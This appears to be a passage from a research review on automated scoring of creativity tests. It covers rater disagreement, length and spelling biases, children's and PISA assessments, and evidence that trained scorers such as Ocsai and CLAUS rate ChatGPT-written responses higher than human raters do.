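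The two students who served as experts were not told who had written each story, but they guessed correctly 94% of the time, so a dislike of AI writing could have lowered their ratings. Two people with the same background are also a very small sample of experts.

### What averaging hides

Developers usually train a scorer on the average rating, which treats all disagreement as error. Suppose two raters reward remote ideas and two reward practical ones:

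| | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Grind a brick into paint | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Use a brick as a bookend | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

The scorer learns to give both ideas a 3, although nobody on the panel would give the paint idea that score. If another rater who likes remote ideas joins and gives the paint idea a 5, its average rises to 3.4, although the idea hasn't changed. A larger panel makes the average more stable, but the average still depends on the panel's mix of tastes. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as a real feature of creative judgement, and compares automatic judges that follow the panel's average with judges fitted to individual experts.

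Myszkowski and Storme (2019), in *Judge response theory?*, also argue against treating differences between judges as random error. Their judge response theory covers models such as Goecke and colleagues' graded response model, which estimates each rater's discrimination as well as severity. Take two invented raters and their chances of giving an idea at least a 4:

| | Ordinary idea (θ = 0) | Strong idea (θ = 2) |
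|---|---|---|
| Rater A (a = 2, threshold = 1) | .12 | .88 |
| Rater B (a = 0.5, threshold = 0) | .50 | .73 |

Rater A is more severe but separates strong ideas from ordinary ones well. Rater B is lenient and gives high scores to many ordinary ideas. Suppose Rater A gives the paint idea a 4 and the bookend a 3, and Rater B does the reverse. For simplicity, this example uses only whether each score reaches 4. A strong idea has a .88 × .27 = .24 chance of getting the paint idea's scores, and an ordinary idea has a .12 × .50 = .06 chance, so those scores are four times as likely for a strong idea. For the bookend's scores, the chances are .12 × .73 = .09 and .88 × .50 = .44, so they are about five times as likely for an ordinary idea. The model therefore gives the paint idea a higher score, although both ideas average 3.5.

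In practice the gain may be small. When Patterson and colleagues retrained AuDrA on scores from a model of this kind, some measures improved by 1% or 2% and others fell by about as much. Their simpler method had already adjusted for severity by standardising each rater's scores.

These models also can't settle a disagreement between experts and lay people, because the usual version assumes that each idea has a single level of originality, θ, which some raters perceive more clearly than others. If 40 students and two poets rated the same poems, θ would mostly reflect the students' taste. The model would then treat the poets as raters with poor discrimination and give their ratings little weight.

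### From one group to another

Agreement with one group can't be assumed to carry over to another. If a scorer's correlation with lay raters is r₁ and the lay raters' correlation with experts is r₂, the scorer's correlation with the experts must lie in the range

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

The middle of the range, r₁r₂, is what to expect if the scorer's departures from the lay ratings are unrelated to the experts'. For a scorer with a correlation of .80 with the first group, the formula gives:

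| Correlation between the two groups | Lowest possible | Middle | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| .22, as for the poems | −.41 | .18 | .76 |
| .71, as for short fiction | .15 | .57 | .99 |
| .80, as for the brick | .28 | .64 | 1.00 |

For the AUT, a scorer trained on one group's ratings will probably rank people in roughly the same order as the other group would, since lay and trained raters mostly agree on that order. But Hass and colleagues' lay panel gave higher scores than their trained panel, so a scorer trained on one panel's ratings would need recalibrating before use with a cutoff set by the other. For poems, stories and product designs, even the order is uncertain until some members of the relevant group have rated a sample.

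## What besides originality changes a score?

The length of a response, its spelling and the age of its writer can all affect its score, even when the idea stays the same. Researchers have studied length the most and know how it distorts semantic-distance scores. Its effect on trained models is harder to judge, because human raters also tend to prefer longer responses and the extra words sometimes describe a better idea.

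Suppose the object is a sock and three people give these answers:

| Response | Words |
|---|---|
| coffee filter | 2 |
| you could use it as a filter for when you want to make some coffee | 15 |
| cofee filtter | 2 |

All three have the same core idea, so a fair scorer should rate them equally original. The simple formula that predicts ratings from word count, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, would give the second answer a 4.0 and the others a 1.4. A fourth person might write "filter coffee through it, then leave the grounds inside and grow mushrooms in them". That answer is about as long as the second one, but its extra words add another use, so a higher score would correctly reflect a richer idea. Giving the second answer a higher score because it includes "for when you want to make some" would be elaboration bias.

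### Length and semantic distance

When a program adds word vectors together, longer responses tend to score as closer to the object and therefore less original. *Application of Latent Semantic Analysis to Divergent Thinking is Biased by Elaboration*, a 2019 paper led by Boris Forthmann, demonstrated this bias with a simulation. In *Are longer verbal expressions really semantically more similar to each other?*, Forthmann, Günther and colleagues (2020) explained the cause. If the numbers in some position of the vectors don't average zero across the vocabulary, all the vectors are shifted slightly in the same direction, so even unrelated words have a small positive cosine. As a response gets longer, this shared shift adds up while the differences between its words partly cancel out.

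A simplified case shows the size of the effect. If every vector has a length of 1 and any two different words have a cosine of s, then a response of n words has this cosine with the object:

cos θ = s√n / √(1 + (n − 1)s)

With s = .10, the results are:

| Words in the response | Cosine | Semantic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | .90 |
| 4 | .18 | .82 |
| 16 | .25 | .75 |

The distance falls from .90 to .75 even though every word here is equally related to the object. If s were 0, the distance would be 1 at every length.

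Deleting stop words reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Depending on the list, the fifteen-word sock answer might shrink to "filter want make coffee", which is still twice as long as "coffee filter". The 2019 paper recommends combining this step with a correction based on simulations. Forthmann and Günther's group tried a solution that needed less computation, which was to transform the columns of numbers, for example by centring them on zero. One of the transformed models did best on eight of 12 benchmarks of word meaning, such as synonym tests. This is evidence that the transformation preserves what the vectors capture about meaning, but the benchmarks didn't include originality ratings.

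Maximum associative distance uses only the word farthest from the object, so it should have the opposite bias and favor longer responses, which have more chances to include a distant word.

### When people reward detail

People may rate longer responses higher because an unusual use often needs more explanation than a common one like "build a wall", rather than because of length itself. The usual guidelines also let raters give credit for clever wording, so how a person expresses an idea is part of what they were asked to measure.

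Detail also makes raters less consistent. In *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?*, Dumas, Acar and colleagues (2023) had five trained research assistants rate the answers of 387 children, and found that the raters disagreed more about more elaborate answers. One child suggested putting the inside of a light bulb in a lunch pail, where it would warm the food and make things easier to find, and covering the food with the glass to prevent burnt hands. The ratings for this answer ranged from 3 to 5. Dumas and colleagues suspect that the raters struggled to pick out the core idea and may not have agreed on what it was. A scoring model trained on such ratings learns from less reliable examples when responses are long.

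How can a researcher tell whether a trained scorer rewards length too much? Comparing its correlation with word count to the human raters' correlation is misleading. Human ratings contain noise unrelated to length, which weakens their correlation with it, and a good model's predictions leave much of that noise out. If the scorer's errors are unrelated to length and to its own predictions, then

r(machine, length) = r(human, length) / r(machine, human)

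For RoBERTa's metaphor scores, this gives .49 / .72 = .68. RoBERTa's scores could correlate with word count at .68, compared with .49 for the raters' scores, even if length raised RoBERTa's scores no more than it raised the raters'.

A better way to test whether a scorer overrates long responses is to compare responses with the same machine score. Suppose a scorer gives a 3.5 to each of 100 short responses and 100 long ones. If people rate the short ones 3.5 on average and the long ones 3.0, the scorer overrates the long ones by half a point relative to those raters. A regression that predicts human ratings from machine scores and word count can make this comparison across the whole scale. If word count has a negative coefficient, the scorer rewards length too much.

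This check can't detect a bias that the raters share. To find one, researchers could write short and long versions of the same ideas and show each version to different raters. Subtracting the average effect of length from every score is simpler, but it would also lower the score of the mushroom idea, which needs its extra words.

### Spelling and the order of words

*An Explainable AI Analysis of Automated Creativity Scoring Models* (Geniblazo and Laverghetta, 2026) examines which parts of a response raise or lower its score. It covers four scoring models, for design ideas, short stories, creative problem solving and scientific ideas, but none for the AUT. It uses SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that hides different combinations of a response's tokens and has the model score each version. A token's contribution is the average change in the score when that token is restored.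 The contributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the whole response and a baseline score.

The poster's example is the suggestion "Make the logo pink and sparkly then the company will be successful". "Logo" contributes +0.53, "sparkly" +0.43 and "successful" −0.40. The first "the" contributes +0.40 and the second only +0.12, so a word's contribution can depend on where it appears. The poster presents the prediction of 2.48 as the sum of the contributions, but the printed values add up to 2.05. The missing 0.43 may be the baseline.

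Correctly spelled tokens had higher average contributions than misspelled ones in all four models, although the size and certainty of the difference varied. It isn't clear that spelling itself is the cause. Geniblazo (2026), in *Explainable AI Analysis of Automated Creativity Scoring Models*, notes that the difference may come from the rarity of the tokens or from the way a model splits words into pieces. A model might break "filtter" into fragments that have little to do with filters. The spelling check could also have counted proper nouns, technical terms and invented words as mistakes, so some of the apparent penalty may fall on unusual vocabulary. And if people who misspell words also tend to write weaker responses, their words would have lower contributions for that reason too. Scoring the same responses before and after correcting the spelling would largely show whether spelling itself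 affects the score.

A word's contribution to the score also varied with its position. In the models for design, problem solving and science, contributions began low or negative, rose sharply over the next few tokens and then declined, sometimes below zero. The logo example suggests a harmless explanation for the decline. Its first six words state the idea and add 2.44 to the score, while the last six are only a prediction of success and subtract 0.39. If people usually put the idea first and the benefits afterwards, a scorer that responds only to content would show the same pattern. The averages for late positions are also less certain, because only long responses reach forty words.

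Tokens with more distant meanings tended to contribute more in all four models. We would expect this if raters reward remoteness, and it suggests that trained scorers use some of the same information that semantic distance captures. Geniblazo and Laverghetta caution that none of these patterns proves causation, and they recommend controlling for response length in future work.

### Children's answers and the MOTES test

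Children make more spelling mistakes than adults and know fewer words, and an idea that is ordinary for an adult may be new to them. The Measure of Original Thinking for Elementary School (MOTES), a test for grades 3 to 5, tries to account for these differences. The Institute of Education Sciences (IES), part of the US Department of Education, funded the project, which was meant to give schools a quick and cheap way to screen many children for gifted programmes (IES, *Measuring Original Thinking in Elementary Students*, 2020). Errors in the scores could therefore affect who gets a place.

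In this test, the 387 children in Dumas and colleagues' study had to think of surprising uses for objects, surprising examples of things that are, say, loud, and surprising ways to complete a sentence. The researchers chose the word "surprising" because "creative" and "original" had turned out to be ambiguous for children. Each child had nine questions of each kind and could give one answer per question. The children left 788 of the 10,449 possible answers blank.

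Dumas and colleagues wanted spelling to affect the scores as little as possible. Before the judges saw the answers, one of the researchers corrected the spelling wherever the intended word was fairly clear, but kept deliberate choices such as capital letters for emphasis. This makes the human ratings fairer, but a school that enters uncorrected answers into a scorer trained on those ratings would be giving it different text from what the judges rated.

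The team also built a new collection of text for measuring semantic distance, with 582 million words from children's books and about 49 million from television subtitles, YouTube videos for children and Simple English Wikipedia. *How do the kids speak?* (Organisciak, Newman and colleagues, 2023) found that such language differs from general English in vocabulary and word senses. A model trained on the new collection scored children's divergent thinking better than general English models did.

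Even text for children is mostly written by adults, and it can give a misleading picture of children's lives. One child completed "At a sleepover, we..." with "Studied". The program rated this as highly original because children's books and shows associate sleepovers with games. Two of the five judges seemed to agree, but the other three thought children might well study at a sleepover.

Adult judges have trouble with children's ideas too, and they disagreed more about the answers of younger children. An eight-year-old proposed cutting the brim off a hat so it would look silly, and the ratings ranged from 1 to 4. The child may never have seen a hat without a brim. But the judges read all the answers to a question before rating any, so they had a good idea of what was ordinary for this age group. A scorer trained on their ratings can learn this too, unlike one trained only on adults' responses.

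About a third of the children were learning English as an additional language. The judges disagreed more about answers from Latinx children in this group. One of these children gave "A gorilla barfing" as an example of something smelly, and the judges' ratings ranged from 3 to 5. Dumas and colleagues think that a smaller English vocabulary made some of these answers ambiguous. The disagreement makes the ratings less reliable, but it doesn't show that second-language writers get lower ones. If misspellings lower the scores from trained scorers, as the SHAP analysis suggests they might, people writing in a second language could lose points for ideas that are just as original.

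Organisciak and colleagues also found less gender and race bias in the child-specific model than in general English ones. The MOTES paper presents this as a step towards fairer testing. That hope is reasonable, but less biased word associations don't guarantee that a test measures different groups equally well. A better check is differential item functioning, which tests whether children with the same overall ability score differently on a particular question because of their group. The original plan for MOTES included this check for children from poorer and richer families. Open Creativity Scoring now offers MOTES online, with automatic scoring.

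### Could people pad their answers?

Whether padding a response raises its score depends on the scorer. If a program adds word vectors together, filler should lower the score, or make no difference if it consists of stop words. A regression on word count is much easier to exploit, because ten meaningless words would add two points under the formula at the start of this section.

Padding might also raise scores from a model such as Ocsai or CLAUS, but the evidence is indirect. These models were trained on responses from people who had no reason to pad. Long responses in such data often describe ideas that need explaining, so length is a useful sign of originality. Once test-takers know that length helps, some will write more without having better ideas, and length will become a less reliable sign. A model could therefore agree closely with human raters in a research study and still be easy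 to exploit in an admissions test. The SHAP results suggest that words at the end of a response may raise its score less, but Geniblazo and Laverghetta didn't test this by adding filler to responses.

The test's design affects how tempting it is to pad answers. In an AUT with a time limit, padding an answer leaves less time to find other ideas, but this matters little if the final score uses only a person's best two or three answers. MOTES asks for one answer per question and allows 12 minutes and 20 seconds for its nine questions about uses, or about 82 seconds each. This gives a child who has thought of "coffee filter" plenty of time to lengthen it.

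Before releasing a scorer, developers could test whether padding raises its scores. They could do this without new human ratings by adding phrases such as "you could use it as" or "which would be really useful" to a few hundred short responses and scoring both versions. Since the idea is the same in each pair, any consistent increase is elaboration bias.

### Scoring the PISA creative thinking test

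The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) compares 15-year-olds in many countries. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs it, added a test of creative thinking in 2022. *Envisioning the Future of Creative Thinking Assessment* calls the test a "moonshot" because it covered written, visual, social and scientific tasks in many languages.

The OECD explains that, to compare countries fairly, the 2022 scoring relied on the criteria that people could judge most objectively in different contexts. As a result, it couldn't identify the most creative responses within each country or measure the overall creative value of a student's work. The OECD's *Creative minds in action* describes a follow-up project, from September 2024 to April 2025, in which 15 research teams rescored samples of real responses from 16 national-language datasets. They tried three other scoring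 methods, each with a different conception of creative value. Researchers who automate scoring still have to choose between them.

Primi, Beaty and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Scoring for Creative Thinking*, are optimistic about using such models for PISA. They report correlations with human ratings in the usual range of .70 to .85 for verbal and visual tasks. In a case study of a PISA task about book covers, the automated scores agreed with the human ones and were about as reliable as traditional scoring. Several of the researchers also develop scorers, including Ocsai and CLAUS, but they openly acknowledge unsolved problems with comparability between cultures, bias, and explaining why a model gave a particular score.

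Comparability is especially important at this scale because a large sample reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a scorer's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Averaged over 5,000 students, they would typically move a country's mean by less than 0.01 points. If the scorer also rated every response in one language 0.1 points too low, the mean of a country tested in that language would fall by the full 0.1. This wouldn't change the correlation with human ratings within each country, so even a correlation of .85 in every language wouldn't rule out an unfair ranking of countries.

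Primi and colleagues suggest many-facet Rasch models as one way to study such problems. In a common version, the chance of getting a score of k rather than k − 1 depends on four quantities:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − difficulty of step k

Researchers can include an automated scorer in this model as another rater with its own severity, and let that severity differ between languages to see whether the scorer is harsher in some of them. But low scores in one language could mean that the scorer is too harsh or that the students' ideas were less original. To tell these apart, researchers need something that links the languages, such as bilingual raters who score responses in both.

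## Do trained scorers rate AI-written responses higher than people do?

In the two most recent comparisons, trained scorers rated AI-written responses higher than people did. Ocsai gave higher scores to ideas that students produced with ChatGPT's help than to ideas from pairs of students, and both Ocsai and CLAUS scored ChatGPT's own uses for a shoe and a fork higher than students' uses. In both studies, human raters tended to score the ideas produced without ChatGPT higher. An earlier study of weaker chatbots found no such difference on average. ChatGPT's longer, more explanatory answers account for part of the gap, but the evidence that they account for all of it is weak.

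### What counts as bias

A high average score for AI-written responses doesn't show that a scorer is biased, because the responses may really be more original. Changing the wording isn't enough to settle the matter either. *AI is Misled by GenAI*, for example, compares the scores that Ocsai and CLAUS give AI responses before and after rewording, which tests the effect of style rather than agreement with people. To find AI-text bias, researchers need people to rate the same AI-written and human-written responses without knowing which are which. They can then compare two gaps:

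AI-text bias = (scorer's AI mean − scorer's human mean) − (raters' AI mean − raters' human mean)

Suppose a scorer gives AI-written responses an average of 3.4 and human-written ones an average of 3.0. Whether it is biased depends on the raters:

| Raters' mean for AI responses | Raters' mean for human responses | AI-text bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| 2.8 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

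In the first row, the scorer rates both AI-written and human-written responses one point higher than the raters do, so it has no AI-text bias. In the third row, the scorer underrates AI-written responses even though it gives them a higher average score than human-written ones.

The formula can mislead when a scorer uses less of the scale than the raters do. If the raters score AI responses one point higher than human responses and the scorer halves every difference, the formula gives a bias of −0.5, even though both rank the responses in the same order. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the scores it came from largely corrects this.

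The result also depends on who the human raters are. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' story study, lay raters preferred the AI stories and psychology students preferred the human ones, so the same scorer could look unbiased compared with the lay raters and heavily biased compared with the students. The students could usually tell which stories were AI-written, so hiding the author's name doesn't guarantee a blind rating.

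### Five early chatbots

In an early version of this test, Haase and Hanel (2023, *Artificial muses*) asked 100 people and five chatbots, including ChatGPT, for uses for pants, a ball, a tyre, a fork and a toothbrush. Six people rated the responses without knowing where they came from, and a trained scorer from Ocsai's developers scored the same responses. The chatbots averaged 0.21 points below the people in the human ratings and 0.18 points below in the automated scores. Neither gap was statistically significant, and they differed by only 0.03 points, so on average there was almost no AI-text bias.

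The results for single objects look very different. This table shows how far the chatbots' average was above or below the people's.

| Object | Human raters | Trained scorer | AI-text bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pants | −0.40 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Ball | −0.14 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Tyre | +0.26 | −0.49 | −0.75 |
| Fork | −0.59 | +0.23 | +0.82 |
| Toothbrush | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.05 |

For the fork, the raters thought the people's ideas were clearly better, while the scorer rated the chatbots' ideas slightly higher. For the tyre, the disagreement was almost as large in the opposite direction. With so few chatbots, one unusual set of answers can change a row of the table a lot, and one chatbot gave no uses for pants. Even so, the table shows that testing for bias with only one or two objects can mislead, since a study using only the fork would have reported a large bias in favour of AI, and one using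 only the tyre would have reported the reverse.

This did not show up in the scorer's correlations with the human raters, which were very high, ranging from .78 to .94 across the five objects. Only five of the 105 authors were chatbots, so a scorer could misjudge all of the chatbots' responses to an object and still correlate well with the raters.

GPT-4 came out after the main analysis, and Haase and Hanel had only the trained scorer rate its responses, because they expected human raters to recognise them as AI-written. By these scores, an average of 9.4 of the 100 people had more original ideas than GPT-4. Haase and Hanel speculate that people would have rated GPT-4 similarly, since the scorer and the raters had agreed so well. But that agreement came mostly from human-written responses, and the scorer and the raters didn't agree on the chatbots' responses for the fork and the tyre.

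### Students who worked with ChatGPT

In an experiment published in 2025, Min Tang and colleagues found a clearer conflict between people and Ocsai. *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 202 university students in Germany worked with another student, Google or ChatGPT. The two ChatGPT groups differed in the instructions for the AI. The students listed uses for pants and for a fork, imagined the consequences of a world without food, and then worked out a solution to the most serious one.

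Trained judges rated the human pairs' ideas as more original and clever than the ChatGPT-assisted ideas on all three divergent-thinking tasks, most clearly on the fork task. They found no meaningful difference between the students who used ChatGPT and those who used Google. Ocsai, however, scored the ChatGPT-assisted ideas higher than the human pairs' ideas. Dolan doesn't mention whether the judges knew which group each idea came from. If they did, a dislike of AI could partly explain why their ratings differed from Ocsai's.

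The ChatGPT-assisted responses tended to be longer, so Tang's group suspected elaboration bias. They measured elaboration by character count and controlled for it statistically, estimating how the groups would compare if their responses were equally long. Dolan writes that ChatGPT's advantage then disappeared, while Domanti and colleagues write only that it shrank significantly. Both could be right if a small advantage remained but was no longer statistically significant.

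Even if controlling for length erased the ChatGPT groups' advantage in Ocsai's scores, length would not explain the whole disagreement with the judges. Suppose the judges rated the human pairs 0.3 points higher and Ocsai rated the ChatGPT groups 0.2 points higher, a disagreement of 0.5 points. Reducing Ocsai's gap to zero would still leave a disagreement of 0.3 points. A fair comparison would also control for length in the judges' ratings. Since human raters tend to reward longer responses too, that would probably increase the pairs' lead and leave even more of the disagreement unexplained.

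The study also tested ideas that students wrote with ChatGPT's help, not ideas written entirely by AI. A student may have copied ChatGPT's suggestion word for word, rewritten it or ignored it, and each would affect Ocsai's score differently. Tang's group didn't analyse the conversations, so nobody knows how much of the text ChatGPT wrote.

A prompted model showed a similar pattern on a different task. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared research proposals by people working with AI to proposals by people working with each other. GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals higher scores, but a panel of human reviewers saw little or no advantage. Their ratings differed most on how broadly a proposal could be applied, where GPT-4.1 rated the AI-assisted proposals higher and the reviewers rated the others higher. For whole proposals, however, the difference between GPT-4.1 and the panel was only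 marginally significant.

### ChatGPT's uses for a shoe and a fork

Domanti and colleagues tested responses that ChatGPT had written by itself. They took the responses and the human ratings from their group's earlier study, *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026). In that study, 81 Italian psychology students had three minutes each to think of original uses for a shoe and a fork. They said their ideas aloud, and an experimenter transcribed the recordings. The researchers then gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) the same instructions in 81 separate chats. It gave an average of 43.8 ideas per chat, compared with 15.6 per student, and wrote nearly three quarters of the 4,813 responses.

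To hide who had written what, the researchers replaced the hyphens in ChatGPT's answers with commas, deleted its opening and closing remarks, mixed its responses with the students', and sorted the responses for each object alphabetically. The two trained raters knew neither the source of the responses nor the purpose of the study.

The raters may have noticed a pattern anyway. ChatGPT usually wrote a short label followed by an explanation, such as "Musical instrument, struck on a glass cup can produce harmonious sounds", while one student wrote only "As a musical instrument". After reading a few hundred responses in ChatGPT's style, a rater could easily have guessed that a machine was involved.

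Ocsai, CLAUS and GPT-4o then scored the same responses. In this table, "GPT-4o" is the model prompted to score the responses, and "ChatGPT" is the model that wrote the AI responses. The two groups of students are the more original half and the less original half.

| Scorer | ChatGPT | More original students | Less original students | ChatGPT minus more original students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 | −0.12 |
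| Ocsai | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 | +0.17 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 | +0.42 |

The human raters rated ChatGPT between the two halves, and all three automated scorers rated it above both. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the last column is −0.14 to −0.10 for the human raters and +0.12 to +0.21 for Ocsai. The only gap close to the threshold for statistical significance was ChatGPT's 0.03 lead over the less original half in the human ratings (p = .048).

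Subtracting the raters' gap from each scorer's gap gives an AI-text bias of 0.29 for Ocsai, 0.34 for CLAUS and 0.54 for GPT-4o. But these figures compare different groups of students, because each scorer's results determined which students were in which half.

Comparing ChatGPT with all the students avoids this problem. In the human ratings, the more original half of the students gave about 760 ideas and the less original half about 500, so the average for all the students' ideas was about 2.05, or 0.06 above ChatGPT's. Ocsai's average for all the students must be between its averages for the two halves, 2.62 and 2.70, however the researchers divided them. Ocsai therefore rated ChatGPT, at 2.87, at least 0.17 above the students, while people rated it 0.06 below them, so Ocsai's AI-text bias is at least 0.23. The same calculation gives a bias of at least 0.28 for CLAUS and 0.48 for GPT-4o.

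Relative to the spread of its scores, CLAUS has the largest bias of the three automated scorers. GPT-4o has the largest gap in the last column, but its scores also vary the most. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that scorer's scores for the more original students gives −0.32 for the human raters, +0.27 for Ocsai, +0.67 for CLAUS and +0.38 for GPT-4o. The gap for CLAUS is only 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, but CLAUS gives most responses nearly the same score, so 0.22 is enough to move ChatGPT's ideas past many of the students'.

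Including ChatGPT's responses lowered Ocsai's correlation with the human ratings from .59 to .28, but Domanti and colleagues found that the automated scorers correlated with one another at .61 to .77 on the same responses. Because Ocsai, CLAUS and GPT-4o all have the bias, checking Ocsai against either of the other two instead of against people would have shown good agreement without revealing it.

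Domanti and colleagues used only two objects, a shoe and a fork, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The fork is a particular concern because it showed the largest bias towards chatbots in Haase and Hanel's study and was the object on which Tang's judges most clearly preferred the human pairs. Domanti and colleagues don't give separate results for each object, so the fork could be responsible for much of the gap.

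### When nearly every rating is a 2

The human ratings are a weaker standard than their high reliability (an ICC of .93) suggests, because 94% of them were exactly 2.0. Roughly 100 of the students' 1,265 responses (about 8%) and 70 of ChatGPT's 3,548 (about 2%) scored higher. The raters were good at picking out exceptional ideas, and these came disproportionately from the students. Thirteen student responses scored 4 or more, compared with six of ChatGPT's.

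If ChatGPT's ordinary ideas were slightly better than the students', this panel would still have given both a 2, and Ocsai's higher scores for ChatGPT would be partly correct. A panel that used more of the scale might have found a smaller bias, or a larger one if it preferred the students' ordinary ideas.

The division of the students also depended on very few ratings. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* reports that everybody in the less original half averaged exactly 2.00 for their best three ideas. The lowest average in the more original half was 2.17, equivalent to one idea rated 2.5 and two rated 2.0. One rater giving one idea a 3 instead of a 2 could therefore put a student in the more original half. Students in that half also gave more ideas, 19.1 on average compared with 12.2, so they had more chances to impress a rater. The researchers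 call this half "more creative humans", which is a strong label for such a small difference.

The raters may also have had information that the automated scorers lacked. The raters had to consider how uncommon each idea was in the sample, and ChatGPT probably repeated itself often, since it answered the same question 81 times. In an alphabetical list, dozens of answers about turning a shoe into a plant pot would appear together, and a rater would easily see that the idea was common. The scorers had no such list. Part of the apparent AI-text bias could therefore come from repetition across chats, and the bias might shrink if the raters saw only one chat's answers among the students'.

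### Cutting the responses to their core ideas

To test whether ChatGPT's explanations were raising its scores, Domanti and colleagues cut the responses to their core ideas and scored them again. For example, ChatGPT's answer about striking a glass cup with a fork would become "musical instrument", and so would the student's answer after the word "as" was removed. They took the method from Arora and colleagues, who had found that Ocsai still gave AI-written ideas higher scores than human-written ones after shortening.

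| Scorer | ChatGPT | More original students | Less original students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocsai | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

The more original students now scored higher than ChatGPT with all three scorers, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance for Ocsai (p = .051). ChatGPT still scored higher than the less original students with Ocsai and CLAUS, but GPT-4o's scores no longer separated the two. Domanti and colleagues conclude that controlling for elaboration removed the bias.

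That conclusion is too strong for Ocsai. Its average score for ChatGPT is still well above the midpoint between the two halves of the students, which roughly estimates the average student's score. This table shows ChatGPT's lead over that midpoint before and after the cut.

| Scorer | Full responses | Core ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Ocsai | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| CLAUS | +0.29 | about 0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.77 | −0.35 |

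The midpoint is the true average only if the two halves gave equal numbers of ideas. If the more original half gave 60% of them, as in the human raters' division, Ocsai's +0.14 would fall to +0.11. It would fall to zero only if that half gave about 91%. So Ocsai still scored ChatGPT's core ideas higher than the average student's, and by this rough measure the cut removed only about a third of the gap. The gap disappeared in CLAUS's scores and reversed in GPT-4o's, which were now higher for the students.

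The more original half of the students overtook ChatGPT in Ocsai's scores. Their average rose by 0.10, from 2.70 to 2.80, while ChatGPT's fell by the same amount, from 2.87 to 2.77, so half of the reversal came from the students' scores going up. Removing detail could conceivably have made some of their ideas look more original, but the way the researchers formed the groups is a more likely explanation.

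Dividing people by the same scores used to compare them guarantees that one half will look better. Suppose all 81 students are equally original, each gives about 16 ideas, and the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6. The students' averages will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.6 / √16 = 0.15. The upper half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the centre, so the "more original" students would score about 0.12 above the overall average and the others about 0.12 below it. That 0.12 is several times the 0.03 by which the more original half beat ChatGPT on Ocsai's core-idea scores. For the full responses, Ocsai's two halves are only 0.08 apart, which is oddly little for groups divided by Ocsai's own scores. If the researchers had formed the groups once, from independent information, and kept them for every comparison, chance could not have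 favoured the upper half this way.

Shortening may also have removed more detail from ChatGPT's answers than from the students'. ChatGPT's answers are easy to shorten because they consist of a label and an explanation, and the label is usually the core idea. The students spoke in loose sentences, and one suggested tying two forks together with a rubber band to make "a sort of chopstick". Domanti and colleagues describe removing the "as" from some of the students' answers, and CLAUS's averages for the two halves changed by only 0.01. Its average for ChatGPT fell by 0.29. If the students did keep more detail, the second comparison favours them much as the first favoured ChatGPT.

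Some of the deleted text was also part of the idea. In the sample answers, ChatGPT suggested using a fork as a photo holder "by bending the prongs". Without those words, a reader doesn't learn how the fork would hold a photo, and the answer is less clever.

Most importantly, nobody asked people to rate the core ideas. AI-text bias compares the scorers' gap between ChatGPT and the students with the human raters' gap, and the human gap is unknown once the explanations are removed. The human raters saw the full responses and may have given ChatGPT credit for its explanations. Without them, GPT-4o's average score for ChatGPT fell from 3.49 to 2.06. If blind raters also scored ChatGPT's bare ideas much lower than the students', GPT-4o's new scores would match theirs. If they still gave nearly everything a 2, GPT-4o would have gone from overrating ChatGPT's ideas to underrating them.

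## Why might a scorer favour AI-written text, and could it also penalise it?

Wording is the best-supported explanation for scorers favouring AI-written responses. When researchers reworded these responses to be less verbose, their lead over human responses shrank by nearly half. The rest of the lead could be due to further bias or better ideas, and the studies lack the human ratings needed to tell which. People and prompted models also show a bias against AI-written text, but only when a label says that AI wrote it, and trained scorers don't receive such labels.

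### Five possible causes

Each of the likely causes makes a different prediction:

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Longer wording | AI responses lose their lead when cut to the length of human ones |
| Polished style | Human ideas also gain when rewritten in the same style, even at the same length |
| Familiar text | A scorer built on a relative of the AI writer has a larger bias than an unrelated scorer |
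| No AI text in the training data | The error varies from object to object, and shrinks once developers add rated AI responses |
| More original ideas | Blind human raters prefer the AI ideas too, in any wording |

Only the first four are biases, and they can work together. Suppose that in a scorer's training data, three-word responses average a rating of 2.2 and fifteen-word responses average 3.2, because people mostly write at length when an unusual idea needs explaining. The scorer learns that long responses tend to be original. ChatGPT explains its ordinary ideas as well, so when it uses fifteen words for an idea worth 2.2, the scorer's prediction moves towards 3.2. Length causes this error, but the scorer might have learned to avoid it if its training data had included long, ordinary responses from ChatGPT.

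### Rewording and shortening AI responses

*AI is Misled by GenAI* tests the first two causes together. Marek Urban, Petra Kmoníčková and Kamila Urban gave a modified AUT to seven language models and compared their responses with those of 30 people. They scored the models' responses as written, then reworded them more concisely while keeping the core ideas, and scored them again. They used four automated metrics: Ocsai, CLAUS and two semantic-distance tools.

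The lead of AI responses over human ones is measured by Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The median d was 1.46 for the original wording and 0.80 for the plainer wording, so the rewording removed about 45% of the lead. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average AI score was higher than about 93% of human scores before the rewording and 79% afterwards.

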